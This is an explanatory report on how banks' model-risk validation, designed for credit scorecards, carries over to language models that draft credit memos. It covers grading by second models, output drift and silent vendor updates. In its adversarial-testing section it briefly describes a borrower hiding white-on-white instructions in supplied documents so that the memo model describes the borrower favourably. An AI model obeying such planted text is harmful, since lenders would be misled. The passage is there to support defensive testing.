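# How oversight built for narrow AI models affects the oversight of generative and agentic AI

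## What organisations inherit from narrow AI, and how to tell whether it helps

Banks, hospitals and public agencies have used statistical models for decades, for example to estimate whether a borrower will default or whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A bad model can lose money or harm people, so these organisations kept lists of their models, hired staff to test them and set up committees to approve them. They now also use AI systems that write text and carry out tasks. Some have handed these systems to the same staff and committees, while others have brought them in through a separate process. It is not obvious which is better. A team that has spent ten years finding faults in credit models may be the best one available to find faults in a language model, or it may keep running familiar tests that do not suit language models.

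### A score, a memo and an agent

A *narrow model* does one defined task and gives an output that somebody can check. A credit score is a familiar example. *What is a credit score?*, a consumer page from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines it as a prediction of a person's credit behaviour, such as how likely they are to repay a loan on time. A formula called a scoring model calculates the score from the entries in a credit report. Hospitals use the same kind of model and call it *predictive AI*.

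*Generative AI* produces text, images or audio on request and can be used for many tasks. Usually an outside company has built it. The kind that works with text is called a large language model. A bank can use one throughout its lending business without using it to calculate credit scores. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists uses such as extracting information from tax forms and bank statements, finding the covenants (conditions a borrower promises to keep) in a contract, and drafting credit memoranda, which set out the case for or against a loan for the people who decide. BMO, a Canadian bank, began using a system of this kind, called Aura, in 2026. According to BMO's *Aura* (2026), it gathers information from several internal systems and drafts commentary for key sections of a commercial credit submission. Underwriters, who used to write this commentary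 by hand, check and refine the draft and remain responsible for the decision.

An *agent*, or *agentic AI*, is a generative model that uses tools, such as a database connection or an email account, to carry out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent in the credit department could fetch the borrower's accounts, compute the ratios, write the memo, flag a missing statement and email the borrower for it. Agents can also help check models. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) deals with agents that review a model developer's submission, call tools and draft the findings. The industry uses these labels loosely. BMO calls Aura an agent, but the bank's own description of it covers only drafting, so in the stricter sense it is generative AI.

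### The equipment

*Model risk management* is a bank's system for listing, testing, approving and monitoring its models to prevent losses from errors or misuse. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the parts of this system. It replaced guidance from 2011 and does not cover generative or agentic AI. The *model inventory* lists the models in use, typically with each one's owner, purpose, risk rating and review status. In *validation*, people who did not build the model check that it is sound and works for its intended use, generally before it is first used. They examine its design and assumptions, and they do *outcomes analysis*, comparing its outputs with what later happened. *Monitoring* continues after approval because customers and markets change. The Federal Reserve also counts *effective challenge* as part of sound practice. This is critical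 review by people with the expertise to find a problem, the independence to stay objective about it, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed.

Most sizeable organisations also have a review committee, where business, legal and technical staff approve or refuse a system. The data pipeline is less visible. It stores each score with the loan it concerned and, years later, with the repayment record. Outcomes analysis can't compare scores with repayments without it. In a hospital, the pipeline makes *local evaluation* possible, which means testing a system on the hospital's own patient data instead of relying on the developer's results.

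### What the old tests rely on

All this grew up around models with certain convenient features, which a validator of credit scores rarely has to think about.

A scoring model has one purpose, and the Federal Reserve advises further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its purpose. A user can put a language model to a new use by typing a sentence. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) describes a system built around a single language model that wrote seventeen banking documents, including credit reviews, a green bond pitch, advice on the price of a takeover offer and preparation for a stock-market listing. Showing that this system "works for its intended use" would take several validations.

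Scoring models also change slowly. For decades, mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy US home loans, needed a score from one model, Classic FICO, wherever a score was available. The companies' regulator announced the validation of two successors in October 2022, and FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) records that the companies began accepting scores from one of them in April 2026. Language models are replaced much sooner. The AI company Anthropic lists its model retirements publicly in *Model deprecations* and promises at least sixty days' notice. It retired the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November 2026, after fourteen months, about a third of the time between the new mortgage score's validation and its first use. Yet *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that bank validation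 assumes a model that has passed will give stable outputs until the next review.

Organisations can see an announced retirement coming, but *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that providers also update models silently, and that a system that performed well may then perform worse. It recommends tying the application to a numbered version, rerunning a fixed set of tests after any change, and controlling sampling settings such as temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice of words. Users can no longer always control temperature, because Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

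Even a frozen model version can give different text for the same input. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran finance tasks sixteen times per condition with the temperature at zero. Two small models produced identical text every time, but a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only two of sixteen runs (12.5%). The sample is very small (the 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 36%), and even a changed comma counted as a difference. The figure therefore measures whether the text was repeatable, not whether the answers were right. Repeatability still matters to an auditor who has to reproduce a credit decision months later.

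The biggest loss is probably the known outcomes that a validator can check a model against. A scoring model rates a borrower's risk, and the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. With ten thousand old loans, a validator can group them by predicted risk and count the defaults in each group. Parts of a memo can be checked in a similar way, since a debt ratio is right or wrong, and the system that Gibert and colleagues studied rejects figures it cannot match to its register of facts. But a validator has no record of the correct weight to give a pending lawsuit.

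A common substitute is to have another language model grade the text, but Gibert and colleagues found that the score can depend more on the model than on the text. Eight AI judges marked the same seventeen finished documents out of 100, and their averages ranged from 75.5 to 93.4. Three judges would have sent out nine or ten of the documents as they stood, and three others would have sent out none. The choice of judge accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the document itself for 14%. On the first-round drafts, which differed more in quality, the document accounted for 59% and the judge for 23%, so the judges could tell poor work from decent work. But they disagreed on whether decent work was good enough, which is what a validator has to decide, and the study had no human grades to show which judges were right.

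Finally, a validator can often inspect a narrow model and its data and ask why each variable is there, but cannot do this with a language model rented as a service. The difference is one of degree. As the Federal Reserve notes, vendors of ordinary models may also withhold code, data and method, and banks are still supposed to validate what they buy. A bank can also run some language models on its own machines, but access to a model's several billion numerical weights does not explain what they do.

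Validators can build on their existing methods. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) extends the standard validation steps to generative AI, placing prompts and fine-tuning (further training of a ready-made model) under model specification and factually wrong output under outcomes analysis. Organisations still need people who can find the factual errors.

### Coverage, detection and response

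Oversight can fail at several points, so it helps to measure three of them separately. *Coverage* is whether the organisation reviews the system at all. *Detection* is whether the review finds the system's faults. *Response* is whether anyone can correct or stop the system. Multiplying the rates for all three gives the share of faults that the organisation fixes. For example, a hypothetical bank reviews 95% of its systems, finds a fifth of the faults in those it reviews and fixes half of the faults it finds. If faults are spread evenly across its systems, the bank fixes less than a tenth of them, even though it can accurately report 95% coverage.

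*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation whose oversight of responsible AI (RAI) had good coverage on paper but poor detection. The organisation had well-structured procedures and a governance team that coached staff through them, but staff largely ignored the assessment templates. One team filled them in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. Asked about possible concerns with a project, a data scientist immediately told the researchers there were none. An auditor counting completed templates would have failed the teams that ignored them and passed the team that filled them in for clients, though none of these teams had looked for problems.

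Response can fail even when the fault has been found. Suppose the validators discover that the memo-writing model tends to leave out breached covenants. The bank could rebuild the model if it had built it, but if it rents the model, it can only reword the prompt, add a separate check, complain to the vendor or stop using the model. If a new version introduced the fault, the vendor may already have retired the old one.

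### What organisation research would lead one to expect

Management scholars and sociologists were debating inherited expertise long before language models existed, mostly in relation to manufacturers, research laboratories, schools and hospitals. Applying their ideas to AI oversight means reasoning by analogy. The original works are still worth reading because they support different conclusions, and each includes conditions that later summaries tend to omit.

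*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) offers grounds for hope that experience with narrow AI helps organisations oversee newer systems. It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment it cites, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than those who had not, partly because they better understood the concepts involved. Similarly, a validation team that has worked on narrow models already knows that a model can do well in the developer's tests and badly afterwards, so one would expect it to find more faults in a language model, and sooner, than a team without that experience. Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that a firm can simply buy absorptive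 capacity, because so much of it is knowledge of the firm's own routines. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, which they called *lockout*.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that prior knowledge helps most when the new thing resembles the old. Experience with credit scores should therefore carry over well to a language model that pulls income figures off tax forms, where every figure has a right answer. It should carry over less well to the memo, and perhaps hardly at all to an agent with an email account. Cohen and Levinthal also thought that when technical change is rapid and uncertain, a firm does better to expose many of its people to outside knowledge than to route it all through a few specialist gatekeepers. A central validation team is a small group of gatekeepers of this kind.

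Levitt and March (1988) argued in *Organizational Learning* that experience can keep an organisation from adopting a better procedure. An organisation improves at whatever procedure it uses, so the procedure succeeds more often and the organisation uses it more. When a better procedure comes along, people are unskilled at it, get poor results and go back to the old one. Levitt and March called this a *competency trap* and gave the standard typewriter keyboard as an example. March argued more generally in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that growing skill at existing procedures makes experimenting with others less attractive.

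In a credit department, for example, validators could write five hundred questions with known answers, run the memo model on them and report a percentage within a week. Reading two hundred memos against the borrowers' files would take months and at first produce mainly disagreements. The validators would therefore choose the questions, and their coverage would look excellent. But they would still detect only the kinds of fault that question sets can catch, and the most practised teams would find it hardest to move beyond these.

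Levitt and March argued that an organisation is unlikely to keep an inferior routine for long if the alternative is much better, and that learning the new routine quickly lowers the risk of getting trapped. A conspicuous failure that the old tests missed should therefore persuade people to change routines. But Levitt and March also described *superstitious learning*, where an organisation feels sure it has learned something but is wrong about the causes. In very good times almost any routine seems to work, so a bank with few loan losses in a boom will think well of its memo reviews whatever the reviewers do.

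The two papers are less opposed than this suggests. Cohen and Levinthal cite the competency trap in a footnote, as a result similar to the lockout they describe. In both papers, what an organisation can learn now depends on what it practised before. The main question for AI oversight is whether checking a score and checking a memo are the same practice, which theory alone can't settle.

Both also assume that the purpose of a review is to find faults. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) does not. It argues that organisations adopt departments, programmes and procedures because society regards them as proper, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. Where a procedure interferes with daily work, the organisation separates the two, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*, and inspection becomes ceremonial. They expected this most where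 outputs are hard to appraise. By that reasoning, reviews of memos should be more ceremonial than reviews of scores, even in the same bank under the same committee. Coverage should also rise with pressure from regulators and clients, while detection and response stay the same.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, calls this "symbolic compliance" and cautiously suggests that it may already be emerging in corporate AI review. The team that filled in its templates for clients fits the description. Meyer and Rowan thought, however, that people in such organisations often work informally and in good faith to make things come right, and they were not alleging fraud. An underwriter who distrusts a draft and rereads the whole loan file is doing real oversight that no inventory will show.

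High coverage is what one would expect on any of these accounts, so coverage figures cannot decide between them. Only detection and response can.

### Why comparing organisations misleads

Comparing organisations that already had validation teams with organisations that did not would not by itself show whether the teams make language models cause fewer problems, because the two groups differ in other ways. The Federal Reserve expects its guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and accepts that a bank with simple operations may manage its models less rigorously. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of a startup where one officer had been doing the governance work alone, notes that dedicated teams are not feasible for smaller organisations. An organisation with validators will therefore tend to have more money, more lawyers, better data and more leverage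 over its vendors. If its language models behave better, any of these could be the reason. Surveys of US hospitals have the same problem.

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* describes a smaller version of this mistake. Comparing validation by an AI agent with validation by hand attributes to the agent any gains from the digitised evidence and automated tests introduced with it. A fair comparison gives the manual validators the same evidence and tests, so that only the agent differs. For organisational experience, the equivalent would be to compare two banks of similar size and budget, one with a history of validation and one without. Such pairs will be hard to find, because size and budget are much of the reason a bank has validators.

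Counting honestly reported faults biases the comparison against experienced organisations, because they find more of them. Imagine two banks whose memo systems have a hundred faults each. Experienced validators at one bank find and log forty, while the other bank takes a casual look and finds five. In a table of reported faults, the careful bank looks eight times worse. Meyer and Rowan observed that inspection can uncover things that damage an organisation's legitimacy, which gives organisations a standing reason not to inspect too hard. Wealth biases the comparison in favour of experienced organisations, but there is no reason to assume that the two biases cancel out.

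A cleaner measure would be to plant known errors in a batch of memos and count how many each team catches and gets fixed. Without such a test, the most useful evidence comes from following one organisation as it moves from narrow models to general ones, and from failures where investigators could establish who reviewed the system, what they looked for, and who could turn it off.

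## US banks' 2011 validation rules applied to a language model

American banks checked their models under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* from 2011 until April 2026, when regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that came with it. Many validators learned to check models under this guidance, so they would naturally try its tests first on a language model.

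### What the regulators asked for

The OCC's 2000 guidance dealt mainly with model validation. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve expanded it to cover how banks develop, use and govern models. They said a model can do harm if it is wrong, or if people use a sound model for something it does not suit.

The 2011 rules defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could consist entirely of expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. A program that calculates credit scores clearly fits this definition, but a bank could argue in good faith that one that drafts credit memos does not, because a memo is mostly prose.

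According to the Risk.net comment piece *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most banks likewise classed Microsoft Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools and did not validate them. Risk.net's *Risk Management* page reports that of 13 banks it surveyed, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided according to the level of risk. The 2011 definition was a weaker excuse for skipping validation than it looks. Under a footnote, qualitative approaches outside the definition should also face "a rigorous control process", though the footnote did not specify that process.

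Validation of anything that counted as a model had three parts: a review of its *conceptual soundness* (whether the theory, data and choice of variables make sense for the job), ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis. Outcomes analysis includes *back-testing*, which compares forecasts with what happened in a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

The regulators suggested judging whether validators had enough influence for effective challenge by looking for cases where validation had led a bank to change a model or its use. This is a good, demanding standard because a bank cannot meet it by showing where validators sit in its organisation chart.

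The regulators expected the vendor of a model to explain its design, supply test results and state its limitations. A bank that could not see the code was expected to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on benchmarking against other models. It also needed a plan in case the vendor was no longer available.

### Validating a scorecard

Suppose a bank builds a scorecard for small-business loans. The scorecard adds up points for years in business, cash reserves and payment history, and converts the total into a probability that the borrower will default within a year.

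The validator starts with the model's design, and she can work through the whole formula on paper. She asks why each variable is included, whether more missed payments always raise the predicted risk, and whether the loans used to build the model resemble the loans the bank now makes.

Next she tests *discrimination*, the model's ability to tell defaulters from borrowers who repay. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen repayer. With two defaulters and three repayers, there are six defaulter-repayer pairs, and a model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

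A model can rank borrowers well and still get the level of risk wrong. Doubling every prediction would leave the AUC unchanged. So she also back-tests. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, she expects about 50 defaults. Chance alone would keep the number between roughly 37 and 63 in 95% of cases, so 70 defaults would call for an investigation. (This assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession they fail together, and the true range is wider.)

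After approval, she monitors the mix of borrowers with the *population stability index*:

PSI = Σ(a − e) · ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of borrowers in each bin, usually the share when the bank built the model, and a is the actual share now. Suppose half the borrowers used to fall in the low-score bin and half in the high-score bin, and the split is now 60/40. The low-score bin contributes 0.1 × ln(1.2), or 0.018, and the high-score bin contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, so the PSI is about 0.04. By convention, validators read anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

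PSI works well here because the scorecard is a fixed formula, so its scores can shift only when the applicants change.

### The memo writer's design

Now suppose the same bank rents a language model that reads a borrower's accounts, loan agreement and correspondence and drafts the credit memo.

The review of conceptual soundness still applies to what the bank built or chose: the prompt, the documents, the method of retrieving passages from them, and the decision to use a language model. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by validators at Wells Fargo, recommends comparing a generative summariser with a simpler tool that only copies key sentences. If the simpler tool does nearly as well, the bank has no reason to take on the risk of invented text.

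The validator cannot review the vendor's training data, and she gains little by asking the model to explain itself. Breeden points out in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025) that the explanation is newly generated text, no easier to account for than the original answer. It will usually sound sensible, so a validator who counts it as evidence of explainability will be falsely reassured.

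Sensitivity analysis carries over much better, because it needs only inputs and outputs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) tried it on a small lending task in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. The borrower earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year on debts and had missed no payments. The prompt included the rules for classifying borrowers, under which a debt-to-income ratio of 40% meant medium risk. The researchers worded the question five ways and asked it 100 times each, at three temperature settings.

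The answers depended strongly on the wording of the question. When the model was wrong, it classified the borrower as high risk. Telling it to review the ratio did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse. One version of the question asked for an explanation after the classification, and some replies began with "High risk" and then corrected this to medium. That version scores 100% if the grader counts the corrected answer, but those replies are wrong if the grader counts only the first line.

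The test used one borrower and one small, cheap model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and no bank should use a language model for a sum that a spreadsheet always gets right. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how a good memo writer would perform. The grading result is more worrying, because the validator has to settle many such rules before she can score a single memo, and each could change the result.

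*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, a paper in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, proposes similar measures: how much answers vary with the prompt, how stable they are and how well they match human judgement. It reports that a language model used to reduce the number of alerts in sanctions screening improved precision. This use is easier to validate than the memo because an alert either concerns a sanctioned party or does not, so a validator can count the mistakes much as she would with a scorecard.

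### Checking a memo against its sources

A memo does not rank borrowers, so the AUC has no direct equivalent for it. The validator could wait to see whether borrowers with favourable memos repay, but that takes years, and the vendor may have retired the model by then. A good memo can also change the outcome used to judge it, since an underwriter who reads about a weakness may demand more collateral.

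She could instead run the model on old loan files whose outcomes she knows. But the model's training data may include news from after the date of the file. If a corporate borrower's collapse made headlines, the model may "predict" trouble from that coverage. Back-testing would then also give false comfort, at least for well-known borrowers.

A more promising substitute is to check each statement in the memo against its source documents. The best measurements so far come from investment memos. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies over 12 quarters, using only each company's official documents for the period. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims, checked that the company, period, units and accounting basis matched, and then compared each claim with the same documents.

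The documents contradicted between 1.2% and 1.8% of the claims, depending on the system. That sounds good until one counts by memo: between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. A memo had around 50 or 60 claims, so even a low error rate per claim gave a memo many chances to go wrong. (Agents that take many steps in a row have a similar problem.)

The errors also clustered. If each of a memo's n claims has the same independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Codex, the OpenAI system in the study, this formula gives about 68%, but only 37% of its memos contained an error. Those memos had three errors on average, and 25 of Codex's 360 memos had six or more. An underwriter who finds one mistake in a draft should therefore distrust the rest of it.

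About a third of Codex's contradicted claims were false statements that a company had not disclosed something. Codex wrote in three sections of its Home Depot memo that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed", but the figure, 0.8%, was in the earnings release. This kind of error is hard to catch in a credit file because the underwriter has no wrong figure to query.

Human reviewers checked 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 188. The program could not settle another 5% to 11% of claims, including some about events after the reporting period, which no sentence in the documents could directly contradict. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos also found that they confused related concepts, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. That difference matters to a lender because free cash flow is what remains after investment spending.

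The rates may not transfer to credit memos. Public companies' filings are tidier than a small borrower's scanned accounts, and newer models have appeared since the researchers generated the memos in the summer of 2026. Whatever the exact rates, there will still be fewer errors per claim than per memo, and a vendor will prefer to quote the per-claim rate.

Checking a memo's statements against their sources doesn't catch omissions, and this matters even more in lending. For example, every statement in a memo can be true even if the memo leaves out a breached covenant.

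### Test sets and human graders

To catch omissions, the validator needs to know in advance what a memo should contain. She can have experienced underwriters read 200 past loan files and list the facts that matter in each, such as a breached covenant, a pending lawsuit, or a customer who accounts for half the sales. Then she counts how many of those facts appear in each memo. A *task-specific test set* like this is expensive because underwriters have to do the reading. It also becomes less useful over time. Once developers have adjusted the prompt until the test memos look right, a good score on them proves little, just like a scorecard's fit to its own training data. Banks already know to hold back some data for this reason.

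People still have to grade the memos, and human graders disagree. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students checked a language model's work on the same 198 segments of text. One judged 157 responses entirely correct (79%), and the other judged 182 (92%). If a bank had set its pass mark at 85%, the model would have passed under one student's grading and failed under the other's. The validator should have at least two people grade a shared sample and settle their differences before any of them grades alone.

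Graders also tire. Breeden reviews psychological research on people who watch for rare faults, including airport baggage screeners and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. People get worse at detecting faults the longer they work and the rarer the faults are. They also come to trust a machine that is usually right. These findings probably apply to memos too, and if they do, a better model makes its reviewers less reliable. An underwriter who has read 80 sound drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

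Breeden therefore says that relying on a "human in the loop", who reviews the model's output, is one of the great fallacies in the debate. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi whom Risk.net quotes, calls human review "the single most important control" for risks such as invented facts. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Sharma wants human review in addition to validation, and Breeden wants people to examine the outputs that another model has flagged. Neither offers published measurements of how many bad memos human reviewers catch. Sharma says his recommendations rest on testing, but he kept the results confidential. Breeden's own analytics company published his white paper, which takes its evidence from other occupations.

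A bank could find out by planting drafts with known errors in the underwriters' normal work, as long as it removed those drafts before anyone used them to make a loan.

### Grading by a second model

Checking every memo by hand would defeat the purpose of automating them, so banks are turning to other models. The Wells Fargo paper describes several automated checks for invented facts. One uses a model trained to recognise contradictions to check each passage of the memo against the source. Another generates the memo several times and looks for inconsistencies, on the theory that invented details vary from one draft to the next. This works poorly when the model makes the same mistake every time, such as reading thousands as millions, because the drafts will all agree.

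A language model can also act as a general judge. Such judges have known biases. They tend to favour longer answers and text that resembles their own, and the order in which they see two answers tends to sway them. The choice of judge can also matter a lot, as Gibert and colleagues' eight judges disagreed widely on whether the same banking documents were good enough to send.

Judges work better when they are asked more specific questions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a judge for financial summaries that receives the source text, a list of key facts and ten types of error to look for, including wrong numbers, dropped negations and invented causes. The judge runs twice, and an error counts if either run finds it. This should catch more errors than a single run but also raise more false alarms. Breeden likewise recommends that people list the assertions that must be true of every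 acceptable message and have the judge test each one. For a credit memo, an assertion might be "The memo mentions every covenant breach listed in the compliance certificate."

Breeden thinks this removes the problem of a judge that shares the writer's biases. It probably removes much of the problem, since the judge no longer decides what "good" means. But the judge still has to find the breach in the certificate, and it may miss the same badly scanned page that the writer missed.

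How often judges miss errors depends heavily on the model. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on 15 categories of error in financial documents. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, found 7% of the errors, and only 14% of its alarms were correct. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, found 19%, and 16% of its alarms were correct. These models are weak by late 2026 standards, and a bank can afford a far stronger judge, but they are about the size a bank might pick to check every memo cheaply on its own machines.

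The judge needs validating too, and existing validation skills are useful here because a judge gives a yes-or-no answer that people can check. Suppose a hypothetical judge catches 80% of bad memos and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Among 10,000 memos, of which 100 are bad, it flags 80 bad memos and 495 good ones. It misses 20 bad memos, and about six out of seven of its flags are false. It flags 5.75% of all memos, far more than the 1% that are bad.

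A validator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If she believes the rate is 4% when it is really 5%, the formula gives 2.3%, more than double the true figure. To estimate the rate that precisely, she needs people to grade many memos, which is the work the judge was supposed to save. The Wells Fargo paper also concludes that people must grade a sample to establish how wrong the automated score may be.

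### Trying to break it

Validators test a scorecard by feeding in extreme values to see where it fails. The equivalent for a language model is *adversarial testing*, where testers construct hard or hostile cases. For the memo writer, they might use two subsidiaries with nearly identical names, accounts that switch from thousands to millions halfway through, or a covenant waiver that expired last month. They should also try hiding instructions to describe the borrower favourably in white text on a white page, because the borrower supplies many of the documents and has an obvious motive to do this.

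These tests find faults that a random sample would almost never contain. They cannot be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty. If a model that writes memos fails 30 of 100 hostile cases, that result does not show how many ordinary memos are bad.

### Three hundred clean memos

To estimate an error rate, the validator needs a random sample. Reading 300 memos would take her weeks, and if she found no serious errors, many committees would be satisfied.

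But if 1% of all memos had serious errors, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence she can rule out only error rates above about 1%. If the bank produces 100,000 memos, about 1,000 of them could still have serious errors. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit on the error rate. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, she would have to read about 3,000 memos and find no serious errors.

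The 1% limit holds only if she notices every serious error and the 300 memos resemble future ones. If she notices only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to 2%. Ten memos on each of 30 borrowers would provide much less evidence than one memo on each of 300, because one borrower's confusing accounts may cause errors in all ten of its memos.

The same arithmetic applies to any model that a validator knows only through its outputs. With a scorecard, she also has the formula, so she can calculate how it will score a borrower who was not in the sample, and she knows that two nearly identical borrowers will usually get nearly identical scores. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will usually give similar outputs for nearly identical inputs, so its validator has to rely mostly on the sample.

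### When the vendor changes the model

All of these results apply only to the version that the validator tested. A typical rented model does not learn from each memo it writes, and usually changes only when the vendor changes it. Breeden's argument that one-off validation cannot be enough because language models continuously learn and adapt is therefore not quite right for such a model. Vendor changes may be worse for the bank than continuous learning, since they can take effect overnight and affect every memo.

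PSI on the inputs will not show a change in the memos, because it is zero whenever the bank's mix of borrowers is the same as last month. The validator found PSI reassuring for her scorecard, but relying on it for the language model would give her false confidence.

Such changes do happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that queried 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the next fragment of text, which can shift even when the visible answer does not. The monitor detected 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, or about one service in seven. A shift in probabilities does not mean that the text got worse. When the researchers asked about some earlier cases, two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it made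 changes regularly.

Asking the vendor for a fixed version helps, if the vendor offers one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine used dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that customers could hold fixed, and only two published a central list of which version each general name referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service while it replaced the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. The study did not look at private contracts, in which a large bank may negotiate better terms.

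Fixing the model version keeps only part of the system constant. The vendor can still change the safety filters, the hidden instructions or the routing of requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests. It proposes that customers block any update that falls below a set standard on their regular tests. That is sound advice for updates the vendor announces, but to catch unannounced ones the bank has to keep running the tests on a schedule, and it may still notice a change too late.

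PSI can still be useful if the validator calculates it on the model's outputs instead of its inputs. Suppose she has the memo writer process the same set of old loan files every week. At approval it recommended closer monitoring for 5% of these borrowers, and this week it recommends it for 20%. The PSI on the inputs is zero because the files have not changed, but the PSI on the recommendations is 0.23, close to the usual alarm level. Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose this kind of comparison with related measures of distance, and it works without access to the vendor's model. However, she must reduce each memo to a few categories, so she will miss changes in anything she did not categorise, such as how often the memos mention lawsuits.

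In the 2011 guidance, regulators also wanted banks to record *overrides*, the cases where staff ignored or altered a model's output, and to treat a high rate as a sign that the model needed work. This suits the memo writer well, because underwriters override it whenever they edit a draft, and software can log every edit. A low rate is harder to interpret, since it may mean that the drafts are good or that the underwriters have stopped checking them.

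### Whether validation is possible at all

Some bankers think trying to validate a language model is misconceived. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model," meaning a general-purpose model such as the one behind Copilot. Sharma agrees that such models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense, but wants banks to validate each application built on them so that somebody at least identifies its weaknesses.

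For the memo writer, Sharma's argument is more convincing than the objection. In 2011 the regulators told banks to validate their own use of a vendor's product, and drafting credit memos is a specific use that can fail in identifiable ways. The regulators also expected that banks would be unable to test some models fully before use, for example because data were scarce. They told banks to document the gap, inform senior management and add other controls. The objection is much stronger for Copilot itself. Staff can use it for anything, so it has no intended use to validate against, and a bank would first have to decide which uses to permit.

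The providers' terms of service can also hinder testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had clauses that restricted benchmarking or might discourage outside testing. A bank's lawyers should read the terms before its validators plan any tests.

Under the 2011 guidance, if the validator finds a serious fault, the bank should refuse to use the model, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until someone resolves the problem. A bank can replace a faulty scorecard with the previous version, but the fallback for the memo writer is human underwriters. Breeden warns that a bank with no workable fallback will keep running a system it knows is faulty. He recommends deciding in advance which results will trigger a shutdown, and keeping the alternative in use for a small share of the work. For credit memos, underwriters would keep writing some from scratch. This would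 cost money every month, but it would maintain their skill and give the validator new human memos to compare with the machine's.

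## US regulators take generative AI out of the model guidance in 2026

The regulators withdrew the 2011 guidance while banks were still working out how to apply its tests to language models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, jointly issued a replacement. Bankers call it SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13. It applies to credit scores and other narrow models, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agents.

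### What changed in April

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, had wanted the regulators to repeal the 2011 guidance. According to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*, senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed because they wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. The guidance also gave these executives' departments much of their authority. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a client note from the law firm Orrick, mentions the milder complaint that the guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the regulators intended, especially at small banks.

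The regulators still expect banks to manage model risk, but they ask for less. Another law firm's memo, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), compares the 2011 and 2026 versions. In 2011 the regulators wanted banks to review every model at least once a year, but they now set no schedule. They used to suggest ways to keep validators independent, such as tying their pay to the quality of their reviews, and now ask only for enough independence to stay objective. They also no longer ask explicitly for a contingency plan in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable.

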